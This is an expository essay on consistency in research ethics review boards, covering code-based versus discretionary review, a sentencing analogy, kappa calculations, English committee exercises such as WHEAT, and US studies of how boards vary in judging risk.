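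The proposal to have boards apply a written code, instead of judging ethics directly, rests on practicality, publicity and the separation of powers. A code is practical because checking a consent form against a list is easier than settling what respect for participants requires. It is public because researchers can read it before they write a protocol. It also separates powers by letting one body write the rules and another apply them. A board that judges ethics directly must be free to improve its standards in the middle of a review, so it makes the rules as it applies them.

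Under this system, Brant's chair could not demand paper signatures unless the code required them. Corley's refusal is harder to classify because Corley rated the survey's risk as more than minimal. Since "minimal risk" is a term in the code, Corley could claim to have applied the code faithfully. Moore and Donnelly oppose codes that leave the ethical question to the board, for instance by requiring it to approve whatever is acceptable. The federal criteria come close to that whenever they use a word like "reasonable". Schaefer (2016), in *Code-consistent ethics review*, points out that the proposal would probably mean rewriting almost every existing code to remove discretion.

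### What a code leaves out

Rhodes (2016), in *The goodness of ethics in research ethics review*, concedes that boards would disagree less if they only applied regulations, but considers inconsistency a minor problem compared with the value of ethical judgment. Because general regulations have to be applied to specific studies, a study can break the wording of a rule and still be ethical.

The philosopher Julian Savulescu, who also replied to Moore and Donnelly, wants boards to have more ethical expertise. He attributes the death of Ellen Roche, a volunteer in a US study, to a review board's failure to require a systematic search of earlier research. A board that checked only for consistency with the code would have had no reason to ask for that search unless the code mentioned it. Moore and Donnelly's supporters can answer that the code should then be amended, but the change would protect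 only later volunteers. Savulescu had earlier suggested replacing the religious member of Australian committees with an ethicist and setting up specialist committees that each serve many institutions.

Trace and Kolstoe agree in *Reviewing code consistency is important* that boards should become more expert, but mainly in judging the science and the research team. British guidance tells committees not to carry out additional scientific review. Trace and Kolstoe analysed the records of test exercises run by the Health Research Authority and found that committees nevertheless receive weak protocols from clinicians with no research experience and from students with little support. Some applicants argue that a study has no risks because it is only a questionnaire. A badly designed study exposes participants to risk and teaches nothing, and they think nobody else in the present system would stop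 it.

Trace and Kolstoe admit that English committees are poorly equipped for this. Most members are not specialists, and they form a general "feel" for a project and its team based on the many others they have reviewed. This worries Moore and Donnelly because researchers cannot know in advance how a committee will feel. Trace and Kolstoe suggest that professional committees may be needed.

Schaefer tries to keep both the code and the board's own judgment. A board must refuse a study that breaks the code, whatever its members think. But codes mostly set out when a board must refuse, and seldom when it must approve, so the board may also refuse a study that keeps every rule if members find it unethical. This gives participants a second layer of protection without requiring the board to contradict the code. However, boards can only be stricter than the code. They can disagree about how much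 stricter to be, and they must still refuse a harmless study that breaks the wording of a rule, which is the case that troubles Rhodes.

Many boards may check compliance more than they make ethical judgments. Kolstoe and Carpenter debate this in *Can a one-size-fits-all research ethics review process work across all disciplines?* (2023). Carpenter, who chairs a committee, says committees are often "compliance checkers" that rarely draw on ethical theory. Kolstoe, who also chairs committees, disagrees and thinks qualified individuals should check compliance so that the group can discuss the harder ethical questions.

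### The decision-maker's dilemma

In *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan describe the "decision-maker's dilemma". They think anyone who must regularly make complex moral decisions faces it. Discretion lets decision-makers consider moral factors that a fixed procedure excludes, but it makes their decisions inconsistent. The three researchers choose discretion, with safeguards that would make boards more consistent but never as consistent as an algorithm.

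The dilemma matters more because most cases are not clear. According to *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, plainly unethical studies are now few, and almost any competent board would catch them. Boards spend their effort improving broadly acceptable studies, where some variation is to be expected.

The two options in the dilemma also differ less than they seem to. The designers of a fixed procedure can keep adding factors to it, if they foresee them. The procedure guarantees consistency only if everyone enters the same facts. If the first question is whether a survey could seriously distress students, Ashby and Corley may answer differently, and the procedure will then produce different rulings.

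### Criminal sentencing

Friesen and colleagues support their choice by comparing review boards with criminal courts, where judges also give different sentences for similar cases. In the 1980s the United States tried to prevent this in its federal courts. A national commission wrote guidelines with a table that gives a sentencing range based on the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record. For a mid-level offence by someone with little or no record, the range might be 33 to 41 months in prison. Judges had to stay within the range unless the case had some feature that the commission had not adequately considered.

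The US federal sentencing guidelines show how a rule can be consistent and unfair. For drug offences they treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Even if every judge had followed that ratio exactly, people who had sold much the same drug would have received very different sentences. In 2007 the Supreme Court allowed judges to take this disparity into account, and in 2010 Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to one.

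By then the guidelines were no longer binding. In 2005 the Supreme Court had held that the mandatory system violated the right to a jury trial, because judges rather than juries were finding facts that raised sentences. The Court kept the guidelines as advice, and judges must still work out the range and explain the sentence they choose. Brian Gall, for example, had left an ecstasy ring more than three years before prosecutors charged him. The range was 30 to 37 months in prison, but the judge imposed 36 months of probation and gave detailed reasons. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2007 and ruled that appeal courts may not presume a sentence unreasonable just because it falls outside the range.

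Judges have bounded discretion in sentencing. They start from a common range and can depart from it if they can defend doing so. This approach suits the position Friesen and colleagues take, but courts have advantages that American review boards lack. Courts sentence thousands of similar crimes, so a commission can draw up a table from past sentences, while boards often review studies unlike any they have seen. A higher court can also read a judge's reasons and overturn the sentence, whereas the Common Rule provides no appeal to a higher board.

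Judges without such a framework do not always welcome their freedom. In *The challenges of being imperfect* (2024), judges and prosecutors in Slovenia describe feeling abandoned. They could ask a colleague for advice but had no comprehensive data on how others sentenced. They also thought general norms could not capture the details of individual cases, so they seem to have wanted help with their decisions more than a sentencing table.

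The law professor Christopher Robertson would also give boards a common starting point. In *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*, Robertson describes moving to the University of Arizona and learning that telling people how much a study would pay them counted as "undue influence" there, though other boards had approved the practice for years. Robertson wants default rules for such routine matters, and a board could depart from them only by a deliberate decision. US states already do roughly this with the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, which they adopt with slight changes.

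### A consent waiver under three systems

Suppose the survey team now wants to know whether long waits for counselling lead students to drop out. It asks Ashby, Brant and Corley for their counselling centres' files from six years ago. The team would match the files to enrolment records by name and then delete the names. It asks each board to waive consent. To qualify for a waiver, the study must meet the three federal conditions on risk, participants' rights and welfare, and practicability.

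Ashby's files cover 5,000 former students, many of whom have moved. Brant's centre had only just opened, so its files cover 80 people, and the alumni office has their current phone numbers. Corley's files cover 4,000 students, and the centre promised them in writing that no outsider would see what they had said.

| | Ashby | Brant | Corley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Consent waived | Consent waived | Consent waived |
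| Free discretion | Refused, no reason given | Consent waived | Refused, no reason given |
| Bounded discretion with written reasons | Consent waived | Refused: the team can phone 80 people | Refused: the waiver would break a promise |

Under the fixed rule, boards must waive consent whenever the files are more than five years old and the team deletes the names within thirty days. The three rulings match, but they break Corley's promise and deny 80 people at Brant a choice that the team could have offered with a week of phone calls. Schaefer lists consent waivers among the matters that a code can't settle in advance, because their effect on participants' rights varies from case to case.

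When boards have free discretion, Ashby refuses because a forceful member dislikes all waivers, and Corley refuses because someone remembers the promise. Nobody at Brant asks how many students are involved. The team receives two identical refusal letters and cannot tell that only one has a good reason behind it.

Under bounded discretion, the three legal conditions still apply. A shared default treats contacting more than 1,000 people as impracticable, and a board that refuses a waiver must name the condition the study fails. Ashby's forceful member can't name one, so Ashby grants the waiver. Corley cites the promise and offers an alternative in which the centre's own staff match the records and pass on no names.

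The rulings now differ for reasons anyone can check. But if Ashby's files covered 900 people, the default would not apply, and one board could think 900 phone calls practicable while another did not. Supporters of shared rules and stated reasons would let both rulings stand. A team that was refused could still dispute the board's estimate of how long the calls would take, which it could not do if the board gave no reasons.

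### Following earlier rulings

Boards that write down their reasons should presumably consult them when a similar study arrives. According to *Managing What You Can't Measure*, boards have little access to their own past decisions and none to the reasoning of other boards. Under the proposed standard, a board should rule on similar issues consistently over time, or justify a change by the facts of the new study or a new ethical argument. Software could help by sorting old protocols by treatment, condition, risk level and trial phase, and an AI laboratory could keep a similar file of its hazard reviews. For now the check is haphazard, and Relias Media reports that researchers are usually the ones who notice when a board unknowingly contradicts itself.

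Perry (2023), in *Consistency in Administrative Law*, defends a stricter duty, which would require different officials to be consistent with one another. Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey spent eighteen years in prison for a murder before it came out that the police had fabricated evidence. Different assessors set their compensation. One deducted 10 percent for Robinson's criminal record, and the other deducted 25 percent for Hickey's, which was no worse. The English courts found each deduction reasonable by itself and let both stand.

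Perry thinks that Hickey's assessor should have deducted 10 percent. Copying a mistake is not fair to anyone, since Robinson's wrongful imprisonment was no reason to imprison Hickey. But if the two assessors disagree and are equally likely to be right, the later one gains no accuracy by departing from the earlier decision. If the later one follows it and it was correct, the result is both correct and fair, because like cases are treated alike. So an official should follow an earlier ruling on a like case unless better evidence or better judgment makes the official more likely than the predecessor to decide correctly.

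Applying this to boards would undo much of the tolerance that pluralists want. If Ashby approved the survey in March, Corley would have to approve it in June unless it had, for example, data on how last year's students reacted. Perry holds that the argument works even when several decisions would have been correct, so reasonable disagreement alone would not justify Corley in rejecting the survey. The problem is IRB shopping, since a team could go first to the most lenient board it knew and present that ruling to all the others. Perry's rule would need a way to prevent this, such as assigning the first review at random.

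### Interpreting codes and explaining rulings

Boards that share a rule must still decide what its words mean. When fifteen English committees reviewed the same trial of Chinese herbal medicine, Trace and Kolstoe found that they differed over what counts as "storage" under the Human Tissue Act. Committees may also ignore the rules they have. Trace and Kolstoe write that, in five of the test exercises, the official report noted that committees did not explicitly refer to Health Research Authority guidance that covered the topics at hand.

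A dispute about what a word in the code means is easier to settle than a dispute about values, because the body that wrote the code can publish an answer for everyone. But each answer makes the code longer and moves it closer to the fixed procedure that Friesen and colleagues reject. The body also cannot decide in advance what "reasonable" means in every case, so boards still have to use some judgment and justify it with reasons.

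*Institutional Review Boards and Public Justification* proposes that a board should have authority to restrict a study only if it gives reasons. It argues that every restriction is a moral demand, which is permissible only if no well-informed, reasonable person could reject it. To restrict a study, the board would have to state its principles, show how the study violates them, and cite public documents that defend them. It would not have to give reasons for approvals. Suppose a team miscalculates and plans to enrol 100 people, which is too few. Board members may disagree about the right number, but they can still require the team to choose any number within the range that informed people would accept.

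The test would reduce the differences between boards, mostly by making the stricter ones more lenient. Corley could not refuse the survey if Ashby's reviewers, with equally good evidence, had reasonably judged it acceptable. That seems right when the worst outcome is that a participant is upset for an evening. It is much harder to accept for a drug trial in which a few patients may die, because the board would have to let the trial go ahead whenever reviewers reasonably disagreed about whether the benefits justified the deaths.

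The other worry is that boards may decide first and find reasons afterwards. Trace and Kolstoe suggest that committees which reject a study without clear reasons may be acting on intuition. They also report that the verdicts of English committees have become more alike over time, while the reasons in their minutes still vary widely. If the reasons produced the verdicts, one might expect both to converge. But the same pattern could arise when committees do reason first, because almost any concern can lead to a provisional opinion, and committees with unrelated concerns will often return the same one. Nobody can tell from the minutes alone which explanation is true.

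A reason can bind a board even if the board made it up after reaching its decision. If Brant writes that a survey about drinking needs paper signatures because the answers are sensitive, the next team can ask why the board let an earlier drinking survey record consent with a tick-box. The chair must then find a relevant difference between the two surveys or drop the demand.

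## How much boards differ on identical protocols

Researchers have measured how often boards disagree by sending one protocol to several boards as a test, and by recording how each site's board handled a real multi-site study. With either method, boards seldom disagree about whether to approve a study unless it is contentious. They differ far more over how closely to review a study, what changes to require, and why.

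### Three flawed protocols

In an early test, *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz submitted the same three protocols to 32 boards at major US universities with medical colleges. Of these, 22 boards reviewed the protocols and documented their judgments. According to the National Academies summary, each protocol raised serious ethical issues and had flaws in its scientific design and an incomplete consent form.

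The boards were fairly consistent in objecting to the consent forms, but not in identifying what was wrong with them. Two research teams that submitted the same defective form could therefore receive different lists of corrections, and each could correct everything on its list and still have a defective form.

It is less clear how many boards approved the protocols. According to the National Academies summary, a substantial number approved the flawed designs, but the abstract of Goldman and Katz's paper conflicts with this. Both accounts could be right if some boards accepted a design but held up the study over its consent form. The study is better evidence about the boards' objections than about their decisions.

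The chair of one of the boards later challenged Goldman and Katz, arguing that boards did not need more regulation to make them consistent and that judging scientific design was not part of a board's job. If the chair was right about scientific design, a board that approved a badly designed study had not necessarily made a mistake.

Ten of the 32 boards did not take part, and those that did presumably knew that nobody would enrol in these studies. The test is also more than forty years old and predates the Common Rule of 1991.

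### One real study at dozens of US sites

Real multi-site studies are a less artificial test, because each board expects its ruling to take effect. Green and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, followed one observational study through review at 43 sites. One site exempted it, 10 gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it.

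There is a 44 percent chance that two sites picked at random from the 43 handled the study differently, but only a 5 percent chance that one of them rejected it. Researchers still face very different treatment when one site exempts a study and another requires a full board meeting.

One board reviewed the study for two of the sites and ruled differently for each. Unless the sites differed in a way that affected the study's risks, the board was inconsistent with itself. Supporters of varied rulings can explain why two boards might weigh risk differently, but that explanation doesn't apply to different rulings by the same board.

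McWilliams and colleagues (2003), in *Problematic Variation in Local Institutional Review of a Multicenter Genetic Epidemiology Study*, found similar disagreement about risk when they surveyed 31 boards that had reviewed the same genetic study of people with cystic fibrosis. The boards' risk ratings ranged from minimal to high. These ratings help decide the level of review and whether a board may waive consent, so disagreement about risk affects much of the rest of the ruling.

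Boards that approve the same study can approve different versions of it. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman and colleagues, 2001) compared 16 consent forms from a single multi-site trial. Only three forms had all the basic elements that federal regulations require. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The forms' reading levels ranged from eighth grade (about age 13) to university. Three of the boards allowed prisoners to enrol.

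The missing elements are harder to defend than the decision about prisoners. Careful boards might disagree about whether prisoners can consent freely to a trial, but a board that leaves out an element the regulations require has made an error, unless it had grounds to waive that element. Some of the variation in this trial therefore probably came from boards that failed to apply a written rule.

Much of the American evidence comes from investigators whose own studies went through the boards. *Variation in Institutional Review Board Responses to a Standard Protocol* (Stair et al., 2001) describes how 44 boards handled one asthma trial protocol, based on a survey of investigators at the sites. Investigators know what a board demanded but may not know what its members discussed, and those who spent months on revisions may remember the petty demands best. Teams are also more likely to publish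 an account when the reviews went badly, so the published studies probably overstate how much boards differ on an ordinary protocol.

### Correcting for agreement by chance

Researchers can easily misread even a correct count of verdicts. Two boards that approve nearly everything will agree most of the time, whether or not they judge studies the same way. The kappa statistic allows for this by discounting the agreement expected by chance.

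Suppose two boards review the same 100 protocols. Each approves 80 and refuses 20, and they both approve 68 of the same ones.

| | Second board approves | Second board refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First board approves | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| First board refuses | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The boards agree on 68 approvals and eight refusals, so their raw agreement is 76 percent. If each board had instead assigned 80 approvals and 20 refusals at random, on average both would approve 64 percent of the protocols (0.8 × 0.8) and both would refuse 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68 percent by chance.

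Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means that the boards agree no more often than they would by chance. These two boards achieved a quarter of the possible improvement on chance. In the table, the second board approved 12 of the 20 protocols that the first board refused, so a team that the first board turned away would have a 60 percent chance of approval from the second.

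Kappa can mislead when refusals are very rare. If two boards review the same 100 protocols and each refuses three, with no overlap, they agree on 94 but kappa is slightly below zero. This is because the few refusals are the only evidence of whether the boards recognise the same bad studies, and none of them match.

Real boards refuse very few protocols. In a 1984 study that the National Academies summarises, Rowan Chlebowski examined the 168 new protocols that one US hospital's board considered in a year. The board approved 28 percent without comment and 64 percent with comments, deferred 8 percent, and disapproved none. But some approved American research was open to objection. In 1996 a federal advisory committee re-examined 125 studies that government agencies had approved and funded in the early 1990s, and its reviewers rated 14 percent of them 4 or 5 on a scale where 5 meant serious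 ethical concerns.

Researchers also need several protocols to calculate a useful kappa. When many boards review a single study, researchers can't tell whether the boards that refuse it are strict about everything or object to this study in particular. Angell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing three English committees' decisions on 18 applications. The committees disagreed on seven, and the kappa was 0.29, close to that of the invented boards.

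However, Angell and colleagues put the plausible range for kappa at −0.06 to 0.73, which includes both no agreement beyond chance and fairly good agreement. They also chose the applications deliberately instead of at random, so committees may disagree more or less often on a typical application. For both reasons, the study can't provide a reliable national rate.

Committees that oversee animal research have done worse by this measure. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, a critique of review boards, describes a 2001 experiment in which Plous and Herzog sent protocols from one institution's animal committee to committees at other institutions. Agreement was no better than chance. The home committee had approved almost all the protocols, but the outside committees approved only a small percentage.

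The lack of agreement above chance is weak evidence against the committees. When a home committee approves nearly everything, such agreement is almost impossible because there are too few refusals for the outside committee to match. The experiment does show a large gap in strictness between the home committees and the outside ones. Animal committees also apply different rules from boards that review research on people, so the figures don't carry over directly to those boards.

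### The Shared Ethical Debate exercises

The Health Research Authority coordinates all of its English committees, so it can compare them more easily than anyone can compare American boards. It does this through an exercise called Shared Ethical Debate, which began as discussions of a single ethical question. In the later form that Trace and Kolstoe describe, the Authority gets researchers' permission to reuse a real application that has already received its final opinion, then sends it to around twenty committees. Each committee reviews the application at a meeting and returns its minutes, including its verdict. A coordinator compares the minutes, and the Authority uses the results to help plan training and guidance.

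In 2016 the Authority asked Trace and Kolstoe to analyse two of these exercises. The first used the trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine of the fifteen committees gave a provisional opinion and six gave an unfavourable one. The minutes did not make clear why some committees had refused the study when others had only asked for more information.

The second exercise used a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who share a bed with a parent. Fifteen of the twenty committees gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. The reasons for refusal were clearer than in the first exercise. The committees that refused thought the study unsafe or objected to enrolling vulnerable mothers, whom some other committees considered a necessary part of the research. This is the sort of reasonable disagreement pluralists have in mind, since a study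 that leaves out vulnerable mothers protects them from its risks but may produce advice that doesn't suit them.

None of the 35 reviews produced a favourable opinion, an outcome the exercise made unlikely because the committees could not speak or write to the researchers. A committee with an important question still open will tend to give a provisional opinion or refuse. In the herbal trial, two thirds of the committees raised worries about side effects or worsening infections that the researchers had already tried to address in their documents, and a short conversation might have settled the matter. Trace and Kolstoe accept that correspondence with the researchers would probably have changed the verdicts.

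The committees also knew that the study was a test. Trace and Kolstoe think some overcompensated by raising a great many points, while others said surprisingly little, perhaps because they wanted to move on to the real applications. Committees might behave differently when a real research team is waiting for an answer.

### The WHEAT trial

Chris Gale and colleagues got round this problem in 2016 by presenting a trial to twelve committees that did not know they were being tested. Trace and Kolstoe call this a "mystery shopper" exercise, after the market research method in which a company sends someone to pose as a customer. The trial, called WHEAT, was real and compared two common ways of handling feeds around blood transfusions in premature babies. A researcher attended six of the meetings and was available by telephone for the other six, though only four of those committees took up the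 offer.

The team wanted to see how committees would react to four features of the trial:

- it would use electronic patient records to identify babies, allocate them to a treatment and collect the data;
- the information sheet for parents was only two pages long;
- the sheet mentioned that taking part in research might itself be beneficial;
- babies would be in the trial by default unless their parents opted out.

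The researchers were willing to change anything else that a committee disliked, but they defended these four features.

One committee approved the trial immediately and one refused it without asking for a response. The other ten asked for written answers, after which eight approved the trial and two refused it. The final count was nine favourable opinions and three unfavourable ones. (A later passage in Trace and Kolstoe's paper implies that no committee refused after receiving answers, but that does not fit their own account of the three refusals.)

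| | Committees | Favourable | Provisional or response requested | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine exercise | 15 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Sleep box exercise | 20 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| WHEAT, first decision | 12 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| WHEAT, final decision | 12 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

The twelve committees appeared to agree at first, because ten of them made the same initial decision. Most of the disagreement over the verdict emerged only after the researchers replied. An exercise that stops at the first decision can therefore miss real conflicts between committees or suggest false ones. Some of the fifteen committees that gave the sleep box study a provisional opinion might eventually have refused it, and some of the five that refused might later have approved it.

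The committees disagreed much more about some of the four features than others. No committee questioned the use of electronic records, and the one that queried the short information sheet accepted the argument for it. Nine objected to the sentence about the benefits of taking part, but eight of them accepted new wording. The committees divided mainly over opt-out consent. All twelve discussed it, and the three that refused the trial considered this form of consent ethically invalid. Two of those three thought it inappropriate for any randomised trial.

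Nine committees were willing to accept opt-out consent, which three others considered wrong in principle. Local circumstances can't explain the dispute if two committees would reject opt-out consent in every randomised trial, and carelessness can't explain it because every committee noticed the issue. A shared rule could help a lot. The Authority could decide whether opt-out consent is ever acceptable in a randomised trial, and each committee would then have to judge only whether a particular trial met the conditions.

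### Counting shared concerns

Kappa works well for verdicts because only a few are possible, but committees' written concerns are much harder to compare. Trace and Kolstoe read the minutes from all three exercises, grouped similar comments into themes, and counted which committees had raised each one. They called a theme a "top theme" if more than half of the committees discussed it, although their published lists also include a few that exactly half discussed.

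They then scored each committee by dividing the number of top themes it raised (those that most committees raised) by its total number of themes. One committee in the WHEAT exercise raised ten themes, six of them top themes, so it scored 0.60. Two committees in the herbal medicine exercise each raised 35 themes, five of them top themes, so they each scored 0.14.

The WHEAT committee that scored 0.60 was the only one in any exercise to score above one half. The average score was 0.23 for the herbal trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for WHEAT. In the herbal exercise, the fifteen committees raised 130 themes, but only eight came up at more than half of the meetings. No theme came up at every meeting, though all but one committee commented on the trial's objectives and outcomes. Many of the rarer themes concerned the wording of documents, including 37 about the information sheets for participants.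 Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some of these reflected the preferences of a committee or even of a single member.

The score is the share of a committee's themes that were top themes, meaning those most committees shared. Raising unusual concerns lowers it, so it isn't a measure of quality. In the herbal exercise, the highest-scoring committee raised nine themes, including four of the eight top themes, and scored 0.44. Another committee raised 37 themes, including seven of the top themes, and scored only 0.19. Even if it had raised all eight, it could not have scored above 0.22.

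A rare theme lowers the score equally whether it is a fussy correction to a leaflet or a danger that fourteen other committees overlooked. Trace and Kolstoe conclude that committees spend much of their time on matters that similar committees do not consider ethically problematic. That is probably right for most of the 37 themes about information sheets, but to establish it, someone would have to read the rare themes and judge which mattered, not just count them.

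The ratio can also overstate agreement. Trace and Kolstoe counted a theme whenever a committee discussed it, whether the committee approved, objected or asked a question. Thirteen of the twenty committees in the sleep box exercise discussed giving participants vouchers, so vouchers count as a shared theme. If some of the thirteen thought the vouchers fair and others thought them an improper inducement, this would still count as agreement in the ratio.

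Minutes are an imperfect record of what a committee thought. A staff member writes them, and some staff follow the Authority's template more closely than others. Trace and Kolstoe found minutes that recorded no issues under a heading but listed an issue of that kind among the reasons for the decision. Two committees could therefore have much the same discussion and produce quite different minutes.

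Trace and Kolstoe think comparing committees within one exercise is more useful than comparing them across exercises, because committees raise more scattered concerns about a contentious study. They attribute the herbal trial's low average to its subject, alternative medicine. Within an exercise, the score can help the Authority find a committee that is far out of line with the others. That committee may need training, or it may have noticed something the rest missed.

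### Conflicts over verdicts and conflicts over demands

Sarah Edwards, who had defended varied rulings in 2004, reviewed 26 reports with Stone and Swift in *Differences between research ethics committees* (2007). Trace and Kolstoe drew on this review, among other works, to conclude that committees agree more on verdicts than on reasons.

Part of this contrast arises because a committee has only three or four possible verdicts, and seldom uses all of them, but can make hundreds of different demands. Two committees choosing at random between two verdicts would agree half the time, while two committees each picking twenty demands at random from a list of 130 would share about three. Verdicts would therefore look more consistent than demands even if committees were equally careful about both.

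The contrast still matters to researchers because a verdict leaves out most of what a committee has decided. Suppose Ashby and Brant both give the drinking survey conditional approval. Ashby asks the team to explain how long it will keep the email addresses, and Brant asks it to remove a question and redesign the consent form. A table of verdicts would show this as perfect agreement, even though the team would have to run two different surveys.

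A simple count of differences between boards gives trivial and serious conflicts equal weight. If one board wants "doctor" in the consent form and another wants "physician", the team can print two forms and lose only time. But when only one of two boards lets prisoners join a trial, the two sites enroll different people. In the herbal exercise, committees both corrected leaflets and questioned whether a placebo makes sense in a trial of alternative medicine.

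Conflicts over verdicts are rarer but harder to resolve. A team can often reconcile two boards' privacy demands by following the stricter one, but it cannot reconcile an approval with a refusal. The exercises suggest that such conflicts cluster in studies that raise an unusual question of principle, such as opt-out consent, or use an unfamiliar intervention, such as the herbs or the sleep box. Across the three exercises, committees refused approval in about three out of ten reviews, likely far above the ordinary rate.

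### Newer studies

The US single-board requirement of 2020 removed many of the cases in which several boards reviewed the same protocol, which Green, McWilliams and others relied on for their comparisons. The older American figures therefore describe a system that has partly disappeared.

Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, reported on 14 boards that reviewed the same quality improvement study. Twelve boards gave it expedited review and two discussed it at a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites required documented consent and three did not. Green's team had found more variation in the level of review, but the two studies required different things of participants, so the comparison can't show that boards have become more alike. Boards still disagreed about written consent, as Cleary had found among American universities in 1987.

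*Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* extends the evidence to lower- and middle-income countries by describing how boards handled PARITY, an international study of critically ill children. Of the 62 sites with information on review type, 47 needed a full board review. Boards waived consent at 44 of 60 sites and refused to at the other 16. A third of the sites required a legal review of the protocol. These boards worked under different national laws, so the sites' circumstances may explain much of this variation, and not all of it should be counted as inconsistency.

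PARITY also covers sites that never joined the study, which most of the American comparisons leave out. Boards waived consent at 82 percent of the sites that took part but at 47 percent of those that did not, and the sites that stayed out were about twice as likely to require a legal review. Some may have stayed out for unrelated reasons, such as a lack of staff. But if strict boards tend to keep their sites out of a study, a comparison of only the participating sites will miss many of the strictest rulings. In PARITY, such a comparison would have found that 18 percent of boards refused to waive consent, instead of 27 percent.

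## What causes the differences

Counting disagreements between boards does not show what caused them. Multi-site trials are natural experiments in how officials use their discretion, according to a blog post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, but its writer knew of no research that had identified the underlying causes of the variation. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from interviews with board members, a survey of chairs, observation of meetings, and experiments with invented proposals.

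### Community values

Defenders of local boards often say that rulings differ because communities hold different values. If so, people who sit on boards should be able to give examples, but none of the 46 people interviewed for *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US* (Klitzman 2011) gave a clear instance of two communities whose values differed. The interviewees were 28 chairs, 11 directors and administrators, and seven other members, and each interview lasted two hours. They came from 34 institutions, out of 60 approached among the 240 with the most NIH funding. All 46 wanted to keep local review in some form, and several said it was essential because it brought in community values.

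A chair in a rural area came closest to identifying a difference in local values, reporting that it was harder to recruit people for invasive studies there than in the city where the chair had trained. The chair attributed this to local people knowing less about research and some having to drive three hours to take part. Those are good reasons to explain a study more fully or pay for petrol, but they don't show that rural people have different views about what is ethical.

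Interviewees gave better explanations when they described local facts. One board reviewed a study of parenting skills meant to help young mothers living alone. The protocol looked sound, but the board knew that the chosen hospital took only private patients, so the poor mothers who stood to gain most would never hear of the study. It asked the researchers to advertise in other clinics too. A distant board could have missed the problem, though it could also have learned of it by asking.

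Klitzman's interviewees mostly attributed differences between boards to people and institutional history. They described some boards as "nitpicky" and others as "user-friendly", depending on the chair, the most vocal members, and whether those members did research themselves. One administrator said boards want to review a study themselves even when another board has already done so, because nobody likes outsiders "telling us how to run our own shop".

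The 46 interviewees had good reason to defend local boards, and the chairs and administrators drew part of their pay from them. Their failure to give an example of a difference in community values is therefore stronger evidence than it would be from critics. But Klitzman had set out to ask about research integrity, and the published sample of questions does not ask for such examples. Only one interviewee was a community member, the kind of person most likely to know of one. The interviews are evidence against community values as the main cause, but they don't rule them out.

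### Vague rules about risk

Asking everyone about the same imaginary participants is one way to remove local differences. Shah, Whittle and colleagues did this in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), a telephone survey of 188 chairs of US boards that reviewed research on children. The chairs rated the risk of common procedures done purely for research, mostly on healthy 11-year-olds. These ratings matter because a US board may not approve a study of children that poses more than a "minor increase" over minimal risk unless the children could benefit directly.

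The last column of this table, calculated from the survey's counts, gives the chance that two chairs picked at random would fall on opposite sides of that line. It leaves out chairs who answered "don't know".

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase | Chance that two chairs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% | 18% |
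| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% | 33% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% | 42% |
| Electromyography (recording muscle activity) | 9% | 44% | 41% | 49% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% | 48% |
| Lumbar puncture with sedation | 3% | 12% | 82% | 27% |

Chairs agreed almost completely about a blood draw and largely agreed about a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower spine. They split over the procedures in between, as pluralists predict.

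The drug study is the most informative case in the table. For most procedures, chairs may disagree because they have different beliefs about what could go wrong. Here, Shah and colleagues gave the risk of death as a number and ruled out any other side effects. Even so, 37 percent of chairs rated the risk as no more than a minor increase over minimal risk, while 59 percent rated it higher. The chairs had the same forecast but disagreed about how to classify it. The federal rules provide no standard for a "minor" increase, so vagueness in the rules is the natural explanation.

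Shah and colleagues also thought the stricter chairs had misjudged the risk, since by their estimate a child faces the same 1 in 100,000 risk of death on a single car trip across town in rush hour. That figure can't be right, because a child who made 500 such trips a year would have about a 1 in 200 chance of dying each year. The 59 percent of chairs who rated the drug study as riskier than daily life may have been correct, but the chairs were still applying the same words very differently.

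The definition of minimal risk is also vague because it refers to the risks of daily life without specifying whose. When the survey described ill children who had already had many lumbar punctures, 38 percent of chairs rated the procedure without sedation as no more than minimal risk, compared with 18 percent for healthy children. Some chairs apparently compared the risk with those of an ill child's daily life. Shah and colleagues say this conflicts with the general consensus, which takes typical children as the standard so that researchers do not exploit children who are used to suffering.

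Boards also differed where the guidance was clear. The federal guidebook said that boards should not count payment as a benefit of research, but 10 percent of chairs said they would count it as a direct benefit to the child. They had either missed the guidance or ignored it. Chairs of independent boards, which don't belong to a particular institution, were more likely to count payment as a benefit, although only 19 chairs in the whole survey did so.

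Sixty-two percent of chairs said they relied on the definition "a great deal", and these chairs were more likely than those who relied on it little or not at all to give a high rating to a blood draw, electromyography and the survey of sexual activity. So the definition seems to make chairs more cautious without bringing them into agreement. Shah and colleagues surveyed chairs alone, and discussion by a full board might have brought some of their ratings closer together.

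### Past cases and past scares

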